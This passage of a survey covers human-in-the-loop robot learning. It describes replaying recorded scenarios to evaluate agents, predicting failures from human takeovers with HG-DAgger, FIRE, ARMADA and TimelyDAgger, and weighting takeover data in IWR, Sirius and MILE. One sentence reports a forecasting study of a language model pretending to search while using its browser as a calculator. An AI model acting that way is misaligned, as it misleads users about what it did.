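New scenarios need new ratings, however, and automating these proved difficult. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) trained Flamingo, a model that takes in images and text, on human judgements of more than half a million Playhouse episodes. Its balanced accuracy was 85% when new agents attempted familiar tasks, close to the human level of about 88%. Accuracy fell to 59% on unfamiliar tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow when no training instruction had used the word "hit". Guessing would score 50%. A model like this could have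 done much of the rating on a fixed suite, but people would still have had to rate most new kinds of scenario.

### Where the scenarios came from

DeepMind drew on different kinds of recording for its scenarios, and they test different things.

The first suite came from a month of play between two people. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in each category and used only episodes left out of training. The recordings show what people ask each other to do. They contain no agent failures, and a capable human usually controlled the solver until the handover.

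*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced a later suite of 162 scenarios. The researchers picked these at random from episodes in which people played with an agent and were told to ask for things they thought it would find hard. The suite therefore reflects what people expected to be hard, whether or not the agent failed. One person asked for a square of four pointy objects. Another asked the agent to lift "the red color object which flies in the air", so it first had to work out what the object was. A few requests, such as eating two fruits, may not have been possible in the Playhouse.

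Takeovers provide more direct evidence of failure, and the team used takeover markers to identify candidate scenarios. But neither paper reports a score for a suite built only from takeovers, and the description of the 162 scenarios doesn't mention takeovers. So DeepMind's results don't show how well such a suite would rank agents.

Anyone building a suite would have to decide when in the recording to give the new agent control. If the original agent picked up a ball instead of a duck, starting the new agent at the instruction tests whether it avoids the mistake, while starting it at the human takeover, with the ball already in hand, tests whether it can recover. FailPoint-X, a later robot study, starts robots from restored failure states. A suite could include both tests, but a single combined score would be hard to interpret.

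People may not be able to tell where an agent's first mistake is, which makes it hard to place the handover just before it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restored the computer's state at many intermediate steps of failed runs and let the same agent continue repeatedly from each one to measure its chance of success. A person with a software background also marked the first mistake in some of the runs. At 5 of the 10 marked steps they measured, the agent's chance of success did not drop. In 30 of 47 failed runs, the chance fell gradually over several steps, so no single mistake explained most of the loss. Ten measured steps from one annotator is a small sample, but four language models that marked the same kind of runs did no better. Running continuations from several points is safer than relying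 on one person's choice, but it takes far more computation, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

### Why hard scenarios matter

The clearest evidence for including difficult scenarios comes from comparing two groups of solvers. One practised with replayed human setters, and the other with learned setters, which are agents trained to imitate people giving instructions. The two groups did equally well in live evaluation, but the group that practised with learned setters did significantly worse on the 162 challenging scenarios.

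The researchers suspected that the hardest scenarios made the difference, so they tested both groups again on the first, easier suite. The scores were equal. If they had relied on live evaluation or the first suite, they would have wrongly concluded that learned setters were just as good for training.

Live evaluation probably missed it because people mostly gave instructions that either group could follow. However, the suites differ in source as well as difficulty, since one came from play between people and the other from people playing with an agent. The replayed setters may also have given the solvers more practice with unusual requests. Sorting scenarios from a single source by difficulty would have made a cleaner comparison.

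Hard cases are less useful for predicting how often an agent will fail in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar replay method to a representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading program then counted different kinds of misbehaviour. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, across several releases.

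For misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that rates would stay the same was about as accurate overall. Still, a failure rate on difficult scenarios should not be read as a forecast of everyday performance. Selecting cases from one agent's failures may also be unfair to other agents.

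### Restoring the world, and the person in it

A continuation is a fair test only if the restored situation matches the recorded one. Achieving that match in the Playhouse took a lot of engineering, and more as the simulation grew. The researchers thought it would probably be impossible outside simulation.

Exact replay isn't always possible on a computer either. When Shen and colleagues reran every recorded command of their coding agents in a fresh environment, only 70 of 94 runs (74%) matched the original exactly. The others printed values that changed from one run to the next. A mismatch can seriously distort the results. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but found 35.2 after release, and they blame the error mainly on differences between the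 replay system and the live one.

For robots, one possible substitute is a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show next. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one that received the first image of a real session and the actions the robot took, then generated a video of what would happen. GPT-5 judged whether the task had succeeded. For six policies with 90 sessions each, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. A continuation is harder, because the policy would have to choose each action from generated images, and an error in one image could lead to a wrong action and then a worse image.

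The other person is also difficult to restore. After the handover in the Playhouse, the setter stands still and says nothing, because the recorded setter's words and movements might no longer make sense. The suite therefore can't test conversations or tasks where one person hands the other an object. It may also penalise good behaviour. An agent that asks which of two balls the setter wants will never get an answer, while one that guesses has an even chance of success.

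The DeepMind team suggested that a trained agent could play the setter after the handover. Research on language models that simulate users shows some of the difficulties. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on the same tasks. The models offered more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A suite built from failures would consist largely of hard tasks, so a simulated partner might well exaggerate an agent's weaknesses.

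## HG-DAgger and its successors: predicting failure from past takeovers

A log of takeovers records where an agent went wrong while somebody was watching, but it gives no direct information about situations the agent hasn't met. To predict failures in those situations, engineers need a score that they can compute anywhere and that tends to be high where the agent is likely to fail. They can use past takeovers to measure how high the score gets before a person steps in, or to train a network that produces the score.

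### Doubt and its threshold

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used takeovers to choose a cut-off. Their car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. A driver took over when the car entered a region the driver judged unsafe, and only the driver's actions during takeovers were added to the training data.

The policy was an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task. In each situation every network proposes a steering angle and a speed. The proposals should be similar where the training data are plentiful and differ more where the data are thin. Kelly and colleagues called the amount of disagreement "doubt" and defined it as

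d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where o is the car's observation and C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The entries on its main diagonal, v₁ and v₂, are the variances of the proposed steering angles and speeds.

A computer recorded the doubt at the start of every takeover. After N takeovers, the threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these values:

τ = (4/N) × (sum of the last N/4 recorded doubts)

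The early takeovers drop out because they corrected a much worse policy than the final one.

In an invented example, three networks output steering angles of 1, 3 and 5 degrees and speeds of 4, 4 and 7 metres per second. The variances are 4 and 3, so the doubt is √(16 + 9) = 5. Further along the road, the networks output angles of 2, 3 and 4 degrees and the same speed, so the doubt is 1. If the last two of eight takeovers happened at doubts of 4 and 2, τ is their mean, 3. The first spot therefore counts as risky and the second as safer.

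Because τ is an average, some of the takeovers used to calculate it will almost always have happened when doubt was below τ. In the example, an alarm set at 3 would not have sounded at the last takeover.

### Tests in simulation and on a car

Kelly and colleagues cloned a first policy from 10,000 labelled moments of driving, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. To test the doubt threshold, they started the trained policy in simulated positions on either side of it, leaving out positions so dangerous that a car would rarely get into them. Doubt was a useful guide to risk, at least in this simulator. The car had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre from starts below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre from starts above it.

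The HG-DAgger paper also mapped doubt for 40 random obstacle layouts and compared the low-doubt areas with the free road. The learned threshold was close to the best possible one on every measure examined. A slightly higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe.

In the real-world test, a car drove through a test area while a computer supplied virtual lanes and obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The published rates imply only about a kilometre of driving per policy, so HG-DAgger's lead over DAgger is one collision and one road departure. Kelly and colleagues say the data are limited and show only that the method deserves further real-world tests. The threshold also played no part in the driving. They left to future work a system that would switch to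 a more cautious controller when doubt is high.

### What disagreement misses

Networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. If all three networks in the example propose 3 degrees and 5 metres per second, and this leads straight at a parked van, the variances and the doubt are still zero, so the situation counts as perfectly safe under the formula.

The networks also all lack the same information. In the driving test, they received only the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The driver could see much more. If the driver takes over because of something those inputs don't include, the recorded doubt may well be low. That low value then reduces the threshold, which causes more alarms in harmless situations without helping the system recognise the hazard.

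Kelly and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They expect doubt to be high where data are scarce, and they planned to look for better measures of uncertainty and link them more closely to risk. But scarce data and failure are different things. *EqC* (2026), a paper on lifelong robot learning, points out that robots often fail in familiar scenes because an object slips or something blocks the camera, and that a good policy may cope well with an unfamiliar scene.

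One remedy is to estimate the chance of failure separately. According to *Physical AI*, a later method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when the ensemble disagrees or when the estimated probability of completing the task is low. The second condition can catch a mistake that all the networks share if similar situations have led to failure before.

### FIRE: halting the robot and asking

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, trained a network on the agent's own behaviour as well as the expert's. This network, a discriminator, takes a situation and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the pair looks like the expert's and low if it looks like the policy's. If the output stays below 0.5 for β steps in a row, the system predicts a failure, halts the robot and asks the person whether it would have failed. The person's response adjusts β:

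- If the person agrees, they take over and β stays the same.
- If the person disagrees, the robot carries on and β rises by 1, so alarms become rarer.
- If the person has to stop the robot because no alarm came, they take over and β falls by 3, so alarms become more frequent.

The uneven adjustments reflect the view that a missed failure costs more than a needless question.

Unlike doubt, this method can catch an error that every network in an ensemble would make, as long as the expert acts differently. But it detects behaviour unlike the expert's, which isn't always failure. Nearly everything the policy does by itself is labelled non-expert in the training data, including its good moves, so a clumsy but successful grasp might set off an alarm.

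Ablett and colleagues tested the predictions on a simulated robot arm, using one pushing task and two pick-and-place tasks. They ran policies from several stages of training for 200 episodes each, without human help, and compared the predictions with the outcomes. FIRE predicted failure better than chance in most cases. It sometimes did better than HG-DAgger's doubt and sometimes worse, and raising an alarm when either method did was generally a reasonable choice. They report the results as curves for different values of β rather than as a single accuracy figure. Predictions did not consistently improve as data accumulated.

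The alarms could also come late. Ablett and colleagues estimate that on the hardest task, β would have to be at least 50 steps for predictions to be right more often than not. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the robot would have to behave unlike the expert for at least 5 seconds in an episode that lasts at most 8. The researchers also acknowledge that halting to ask a question makes sense only in slow tasks.

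Policies trained with FIRE succeeded more than 80% of the time after at most 50 minutes of running, and did much better than clones trained on the same amount of expert data. FIRE therefore saves data, but the paper doesn't measure any saving in attention, even though the method's full name includes "reduce expert burden". The person still had to watch, because the rule for lowering β depends on somebody noticing the failures that the system missed.

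### Training on the moments before a takeover

A more direct approach is to train a network to recognise the situations in which people take over. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, labelled the moments just before each takeover as failures. These labels don't require the robot to drop or break anything, because the person steps in first. Their classifier has separate categories for the moments before a takeover, the takeover itself and normal operation, because corrections often happen in much the same places as the mistakes.

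A second network predicts what will happen next. At each step the system generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and checks whether they lead to situations far from any demonstration. If they don't, it applies the failure classifier to them. It calls a person if several recent checks have predicted failure.

Liu and colleagues compared this system with ThriftyDAgger over three rounds of work and retraining, keeping the number of takeovers similar. They also measured how closely the alarms overlapped with the periods that people had marked as failures, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

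| Task | Final success with human help: Liu and colleagues | Final success with human help: ThriftyDAgger | Overlap: Liu and colleagues | Overlap: ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

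The overlap is low even for the better system, so its alarms don't reliably show exactly when things went wrong. They still brought a person in early enough to rescue most attempts. The method needs a person to watch everything in the first round, because there are no earlier takeovers to learn from.

The same idea works for self-driving cars, where takeovers are usually called disengagements. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work by Kuhn and colleagues, who predicted disengagements from the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected. They needed no access to the driving system's internals.

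### ARMADA: sharing people among several robots

If an alarm is reliable enough, one person can look after several robots. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which each robot works alone until its failure detector raises an alarm. The software then queues a request for help and assigns it to the next free operator.

The detector, FLOAT, compares the whole attempt so far with each human demonstration. It takes the policy's internal representation of the camera images and uses optimal transport to match the moments of the two sequences with the smallest total difference. The attempt's score is this difference for the closest demonstration. The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the scores from successful attempts, and the system adjusts it after false alarms and missed failures. As printed, the adjustment runs the wrong way, since a missed failure would raise the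 threshold and make further misses more likely. FLOAT therefore relies mainly on demonstrations and successful attempts, and uses past failures only to tune the alarm.

After an alarm, the robot can rewind its movements to an earlier point while a person restores the scene. This lets it practise tasks where a failure is hard to undo, such as pouring marbles into a bowl.

Yu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy, which counts failures and successes equally, of nearly 95% over four real tasks. This is more than 20% better than the best earlier method they tested. A separate comparison in the paper gives 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug. With those two figures, the four-task average could not exceed 93.7% even if the detector were perfect on the other two tasks. The reported average probably comes from different runs, but 80% may be a more realistic expectation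 for a difficult task.

The "more than 4×" increase in success rate claimed for ARMADA is relative to the gain with Sirius, an earlier system that gives extra weight to takeover data. ARMADA's success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points over three rounds, but did not quadruple. The share of human control fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started with a larger share because of its rewinding. Policies improved much less when the researchers switched off rewinding, so the gains didn't come from the detector alone.

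With three robots working in parallel, the system collected more than twice as much corrective data in the same time as with one, though people still had to reset the scenes by hand. FLOAT raised a false alarm when a robot took unusually long over a successful grasp, and it was slow to detect a subtle early mistake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it reacts to deviations only after they appear.

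### When to call, and whether a person can help

An alarm that correctly predicts failure can still come too early or too late. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Its detector raises an alarm when the policy's internal features stray past a threshold distance from those in successful demonstrations. The method then adjusts the threshold based on what the expert does first after a takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the alarm came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If the expert does what the policy would have done anyway, the alarm came too early, so the method raises it.

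On a simulated drawer task, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over at the very start and 78% when the expert took over at step 80, with the same number of expert actions. In the early takeovers, much of the expert's effort went into things the robot could already do. TimelyDAgger gave the best retrained policy in 13 of 15 combinations of task and policy. However, in all the simulated tests, the expert was a program, and a fixed rule determined when it took over. People would be less consistent in both roles. TimelyDAgger also did better in a real cable-insertion test with human corrections, but the published results come from selected runs of 30 trials.

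Calling a person is useful only if the person can improve the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) compares different responses to alarms in a simulator and concludes that good failure prediction alone doesn't establish that a person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict how much ground a robot will cover alone and how much a person's help is likely to add. They used 134 simulated exploration episodes with human corrections, plus further corrections from simulated users. The person helps by placing a waypoint on a map, and the robot drives there before resuming its own exploration.

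Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for ten minutes under each of three conditions, while also checking photographs of objects it had found. The robot explored an average of 678 square metres with the learned alerts, 596 with a simple rule that raised an alert if the robot stopped or made no progress, and 569 with no alerts. The learned system also sent fewer alerts than the rule, 10.7 compared with 17.0, and people reported the lowest workload with it. The FIRE paper lacks this kind of evidence about human attention. However, the study covered only one task and most participants were novices. They also didn't trust the robot more with the learned alerts or find those alerts more useful than the simple ones.

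### New kinds of failure

A detector trained on past takeovers learns from when people chose to step in. In a study reported in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. People in Jiang and colleagues' study also mostly watched for a robot that stopped, slowed down or backtracked. A detector trained on such takeovers will probably be good at recognising a stuck robot, but it may miss one that moves smoothly towards the wrong object.

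Early takeovers protect the robot, but they also make the next failure detector harder to train because the recordings contain little of each failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines robot recordings in which operators stopped failing attempts so early that only about two seconds came after the failure began. The paper measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The robot detectors scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks. Detectors for a different policy in simulation, trained on equally few attempts, had median scores of 0.86 or more. The paper attributes the gap to how much of each failure the recordings contain.

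*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test of whether a detector copes with change. It replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms and, partway through, switched to a different task and a different version of the policy. The AUROC of a detector trained on the old task fell from 0.62 before the switch to 0.536 after it, barely better than chance (0.5).

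Moving the alarm threshold, as FIRE, ARMADA and TimelyDAgger do, can't fix this by itself. If a new kind of failure gets a lower score than many ordinary successes, any threshold low enough to catch it will also interrupt those successes. The scores themselves have to change, which FIRE achieves by retraining its discriminator after every episode. Jadhav and colleagues recalculated only the last layer of their detector after each run, using the run's outcome, and reached 0.656 after the switch. That is better than the fixed detector for all four policies, but it still ranks about a third of the pairs wrongly.

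Their method depends on knowing whether the robot succeeded or failed. But once a person has taken over and rescued the task, nobody knows for certain whether the robot would have managed without help. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this in simulation by restoring 40 situations and running each one both with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, which suggests that the calls were generally worthwhile. However, a real robot in a changing environment can't easily go back and try the other option.

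## Sirius: weighting what happens before and during a takeover

Once a good alarm has brought a person in at the right moment, engineers have to turn the recording into a better policy. The obvious method, adding the new data to the old and cloning everything again, often wastes much of the person's effort because cloning counts every step equally. Corrections that fill a tenth of the recording get only a tenth of the influence, even though they cover the parts of the task where the robot most needs help. Cloning also copies the robot's mistakes in the seconds before each takeover.

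### Balancing takeovers against everything else

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calls the difficult parts of a task bottlenecks. A robot putting a pod into a coffee machine, for example, has to make a precise series of movements or the pod hits the rim of the holder, whereas a car can stay on the road with many different steering angles. People tended to take over when the robot had trouble entering a bottleneck and to give control back once it was through. A takeover therefore shows where the bottleneck is and how to get past it.

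Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding the robot's own actions, as HG-DAgger does, can change the policy so much that it starts making new mistakes elsewhere. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps those actions but draws half of every training batch from takeovers and half from the rest of the data. If takeovers make up 100 of 1,000 recorded steps, each takeover step counts nine times as much as each remaining step.

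To justify keeping the robot's actions, they treat the person as an editor of the training data. By taking over, the person in effect chooses a distribution q of recorded runs τ that maximises

E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where R(τ) is the reward a run earns, p is the distribution of runs the policy would produce alone, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The first term favours successful runs, and the second favours runs close to what the policy already does. The even split doesn't follow from this formula. They chose it because it worked well on all their datasets.

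The tests used a simulated arm. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to load a coffee machine and close its lid. Operators watched by video in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. Each operator began with a policy cloned from 30 demonstrations, then did three rounds of takeovers and retraining. For comparison, the operators recorded full demonstrations with about the same number of human-controlled steps.

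| Training method | Success at threading (one operator) | Success with coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and robot actions, unbalanced | 74.7% | not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On threading, corrections were no better than the same amount of ordinary demonstration until the researchers balanced the data. IWR still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on the coffee machine when they trained it on the data that HG-DAgger had collected, so the gain did not come from collecting better corrections. These figures use the best saved version of each policy, which raises every method's score, but the gaps on the coffee machine are large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

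IWR still gives all the robot's own actions the same weight. If the arm drifts towards the rim for two seconds before a person takes over, IWR trains the robot to imitate those two seconds as much as a clean grasp.

### Sirius: four kinds of data

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Robot Learning on the Job* with Sirius, a system for robots that learn while they work. A person watches the robot continuously and takes over whenever an attempt is failing, so the two together always finish the task. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded so far. At the end of the round, the new policy replaces the old one on the robot, and the cycle repeats.

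Sirius puts every recorded step into one of four classes:

- Demonstrations are steps from the full human demonstrations that trained the first policy.
- Takeovers are steps where a person had control after stepping in.
- Pre-takeover steps are the last 15 robot actions before each takeover.
- Robot actions are everything else the robot did alone.

The 15 steps correspond to about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

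Let P(c) be the share of the data in class c, and P*(c) the share that the engineers want it to have. Each step in the class then gets the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Takeovers get a target share of one half, as in IWR. Pre-takeover steps get zero, demonstrations keep their actual share, and robot actions get whatever is left. The network then minimises a weighted cloning loss over each batch of b steps:

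L(θ) = −(1/b) Σ w(cᵢ) log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to the recorded action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. If every weight were 1, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 steps with four 25-step takeovers, the pre-takeover class has 4 × 15 = 60 steps.

| Class | Steps | Actual share | Target share | Sirius weight | IWR weight |
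|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Robot actions | 640 | 64% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Takeovers | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Pre-takeover steps | 60 | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |

The two methods treat takeovers the same way but weight the rest of the data differently. IWR reduces the weight of everything outside the takeovers, including the demonstrations, which may be the best examples of how to do the whole task. It also still trains the agent to copy its own mistakes.

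The weights depend on how rare takeovers are. If takeovers fell to 2% of the data, each takeover step would get a weight of 25, so a single clumsy correction could do real damage. The recipe also needs demonstrations to make up less than half of the data. Otherwise the target shares for demonstrations and takeovers add up to 100% or more, leaving nothing for the robot's own actions.

With a weight of zero, the policy doesn't learn to copy the pre-takeover actions, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either. Sirius therefore relies on the heavily weighted corrections to show the policy what to do instead.

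### Results over three rounds

The researchers tested Sirius with a Franka robot arm on four tasks. In simulation, the robot put a nut over a peg in one task, and assembled a hook and hung a wrench on it in the other. In the real world, it fitted two gears onto shafts in one task and packed a coffee pod in a drawer in the other. The researchers mainly compared Sirius with IWR. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, they also trained two other methods on the data Sirius had collected. These were ordinary cloning and implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from recorded data and learns more from the better ones.

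Success without human help rose over the three rounds, and Sirius finished first on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The real-world figure is less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials per task. If it means percentage points, it amounts to about nine more successes in 32 trials.

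Ordinary cloning did badly because it copied the robot's mistakes. Implicit Q-learning also did badly, even with a reward of 0.25 for takeover steps and -0.25 for pre-takeover steps. The researchers attribute this to the data. A person rescued every failing attempt, so every recording ends in success and a value function has little to compare. The next section covers methods that used value functions more successfully.

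Other simulation experiments support the individual weights. Performance fell when the researchers treated demonstrations, takeovers or pre-takeover steps as ordinary robot actions. Performance was best when takeovers made up half of the weighted data, presumably because the policy learned too little from the corrections when the share was smaller and saw too little variety when it was larger.

They also tried limiting the stored data to 500 runs, out of more than 3,000 for the nut task and 1,600 for the wrench task. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training took about half as long. Most of the recordings in which the robot worked alone were therefore not needed for this training. Deleting runs at random, by age, or starting with those that had the most takeovers did not work as well.

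### Whether the person's work gets lighter

Sirius measures human workload as the percentage of recorded steps under human control. This percentage fell from round to round on all four tasks, and it fell further than it did with IWR.

This measure can make the saving look larger than it is. Each round lasted until the takeovers added up to a third as many steps as the original demonstrations, so the person did about the same amount of steering every time. If that amount is 3,000 steps, a round lasts 10,000 steps when the person controls 30% of them and 30,000 when the person controls 10%. The robot gets much more work done in the longer round, but the person has to watch all of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mental effort and that constant monitoring is a burden. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a successor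 that adds automatic monitoring, tested on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks.

### What it means when nobody steps in

A supervisor who lets the robot carry on is also giving information, usually that its behaviour is acceptable. Sirius uses this information only roughly, by cloning the robot's unassisted actions as if they were mediocre demonstrations. But acceptable behaviour isn't necessarily worth imitating. For example, a supervisor may let a robot take a long way round the table to reach a cup, even though there is no reason to teach the next policy that route.

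Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, built a method around this distinction. They assume that the person has some idea of which behaviour is good enough, does nothing while the robot stays within it, takes over as soon as it leaves, and gives control back after returning it there. The policy gives each possible action a a score Q(s, a) in situation s, where a high score is bad, and picks the action with the lowest. Training applies a different penalty to each part of a recording:

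- If nobody stepped in, the penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B), which pushes the score of the robot's action below a threshold B.
- If the action came shortly before a takeover, the penalty is max(0, B − Q(s, a)), which pushes its score above B.
- During a takeover, the penalty adds up max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over every alternative a′, which pushes the person's action a below all the others.

The threshold is 0 in their experiments. Suppose a model car on a straight corridor steers slightly to the left, and the network gives this a score of 0.4. Nobody steps in, so the penalty is 0.4 and training lowers the score. Later the car steers towards a wall, with a score of −0.2, just before a person takes over. That penalty is 0.2, and training raises the score. Once the slight left turn scores below 0, it incurs no further penalty, and the policy is free to prefer something better. Unlike Sirius,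 the method also teaches the policy to avoid what it did before the takeover. (As printed, the penalties would all be zero if every action scored exactly 0, so the method needs a margin or a suitable starting point to work.)

Spencer and colleagues also prove that a policy trained only on takeovers may recover perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that need a takeover, because nothing in its data rewards avoiding them. A policy can even learn from an emergency stop that supplies no corrective actions.

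A test on a real car at one-tenth scale compared the method with HG-DAgger on a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data, 223 steps of human control compared with 311. But its car weaved, presumably because the data consisted mostly of sharp recoveries. The other car, which had also learned from the quiet stretches, steered nearly as smoothly as the human driver by the end of training. HG-DAgger's steering was about 60% jerkier than that car's. Cloning never learned to take the corner safely from 24 demonstrations. The test covered only one corner and one small car, but the theory does predict the weaving.

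### MILE: a model of the decision to step in

Spencer and colleagues assume that a person steps in when the robot crosses a fixed boundary, whereas *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) treats stepping in as a decision that depends on what the person expects to happen. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop will probably take over, but they are less likely to if the jar is plastic or if they trust the robot to stop.

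In the model, the person compares what they would do with what they think the robot is about to do. They have to guess, because they can't see the robot's next action until it happens. The probability of a takeover in situation s is

p(takeover | s) = E_a[ Φ( ln π_h(a | s) − E_a′[ln π_h(a′ | s)] − c ) ]

where:

- π_h is the person's own policy, from which the action a comes.
- a′ is the robot's action as the person imagines it. It comes from a mental model, a second policy that stands for the person's beliefs about the robot.
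- c is the effort of stepping in.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The logarithms represent value because the model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. The difference between two actions' log probabilities therefore equals the difference in their values.

As an invented example, suppose a person would steer round the jar 90% of the time and go straight on 10% of the time, and the effort c is 1. If they think there is an 80% chance the robot will go straight on, the model gives a 71% probability of a takeover. If they think the chance is only 10%, the probability of a takeover falls to 20%. If they distrust the robot but the controls are awkward, so that c is 3, the probability is about 10%.

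MILE trains two networks together, one for the mental model and one for the policy that will run the robot. The policy takes the place of π_h in the formula. Half of the loss measures how well the formula predicts when takeovers happened, and half measures how well the policy predicts the person's actions during them. Periods without a takeover therefore still affect the policy, but it isn't trained directly to copy what the robot did in them.

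A stretch without a takeover is hard to interpret. The robot may have been doing well, the person may have trusted it too much, or stepping in may have been too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık set MILE's c by hand for each task instead of estimating it from people's behaviour. The values range from 3 to 150, partly because log probabilities have different scales in different tasks.

### How well MILE worked

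In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and *RLIF* (2023), a reinforcement-learning method covered in the next section. After one round of 15 episodes (5 for a lunar lander game), MILE was best or joint best on all four tasks. On two tasks, they also retrained after every episode. Within 10 rounds, MILE matched the expert that had supplied the takeovers, and it then outperformed that expert. Most of the other methods did not match the expert.

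These tests favoured MILE in two ways. The simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, so its assumptions about them were guaranteed to be correct. The other methods also had to work without the initial demonstrations they normally use. When the researchers supplied some for a drawer-opening task, the imitation methods became competitive, though their success rates levelled off at about the expert's.

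The evidence from real people is more informative. A robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, starting with a policy that couldn't do it. With MILE, it succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three episodes each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved. In another study, ten participants controlled the robot for 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover, which would be right 60–70% of the time. So the formula reflects something about how people behave, at least on one task and after they have watched the robot make a few attempts.

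### Late, early and inconsistent takeovers

All these methods depend on when people step in, but people time this imprecisely, most often by reacting late. Sirius allows a two-second window for this delay. If a tired operator takes four seconds, the first two seconds of the mistake fall outside the window, and the policy learns to copy them with the same weight as good robot actions. Spencer and colleagues also mark the last 15 steps as bad, but they do so because their car plans 15 steps ahead and is usually committed to a bad path well before a person could react. If their window is too short, they label the start of the mistake as good enough.

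MILE's formula has no window. It uses the current situation, with a few previous time steps as context, so it links a late takeover to the situation in which the person acted. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that this misses some of the reasoning behind takeovers. A person may see a mistake coming and deliberately wait until the robot has failed in a way that is easy to repair.

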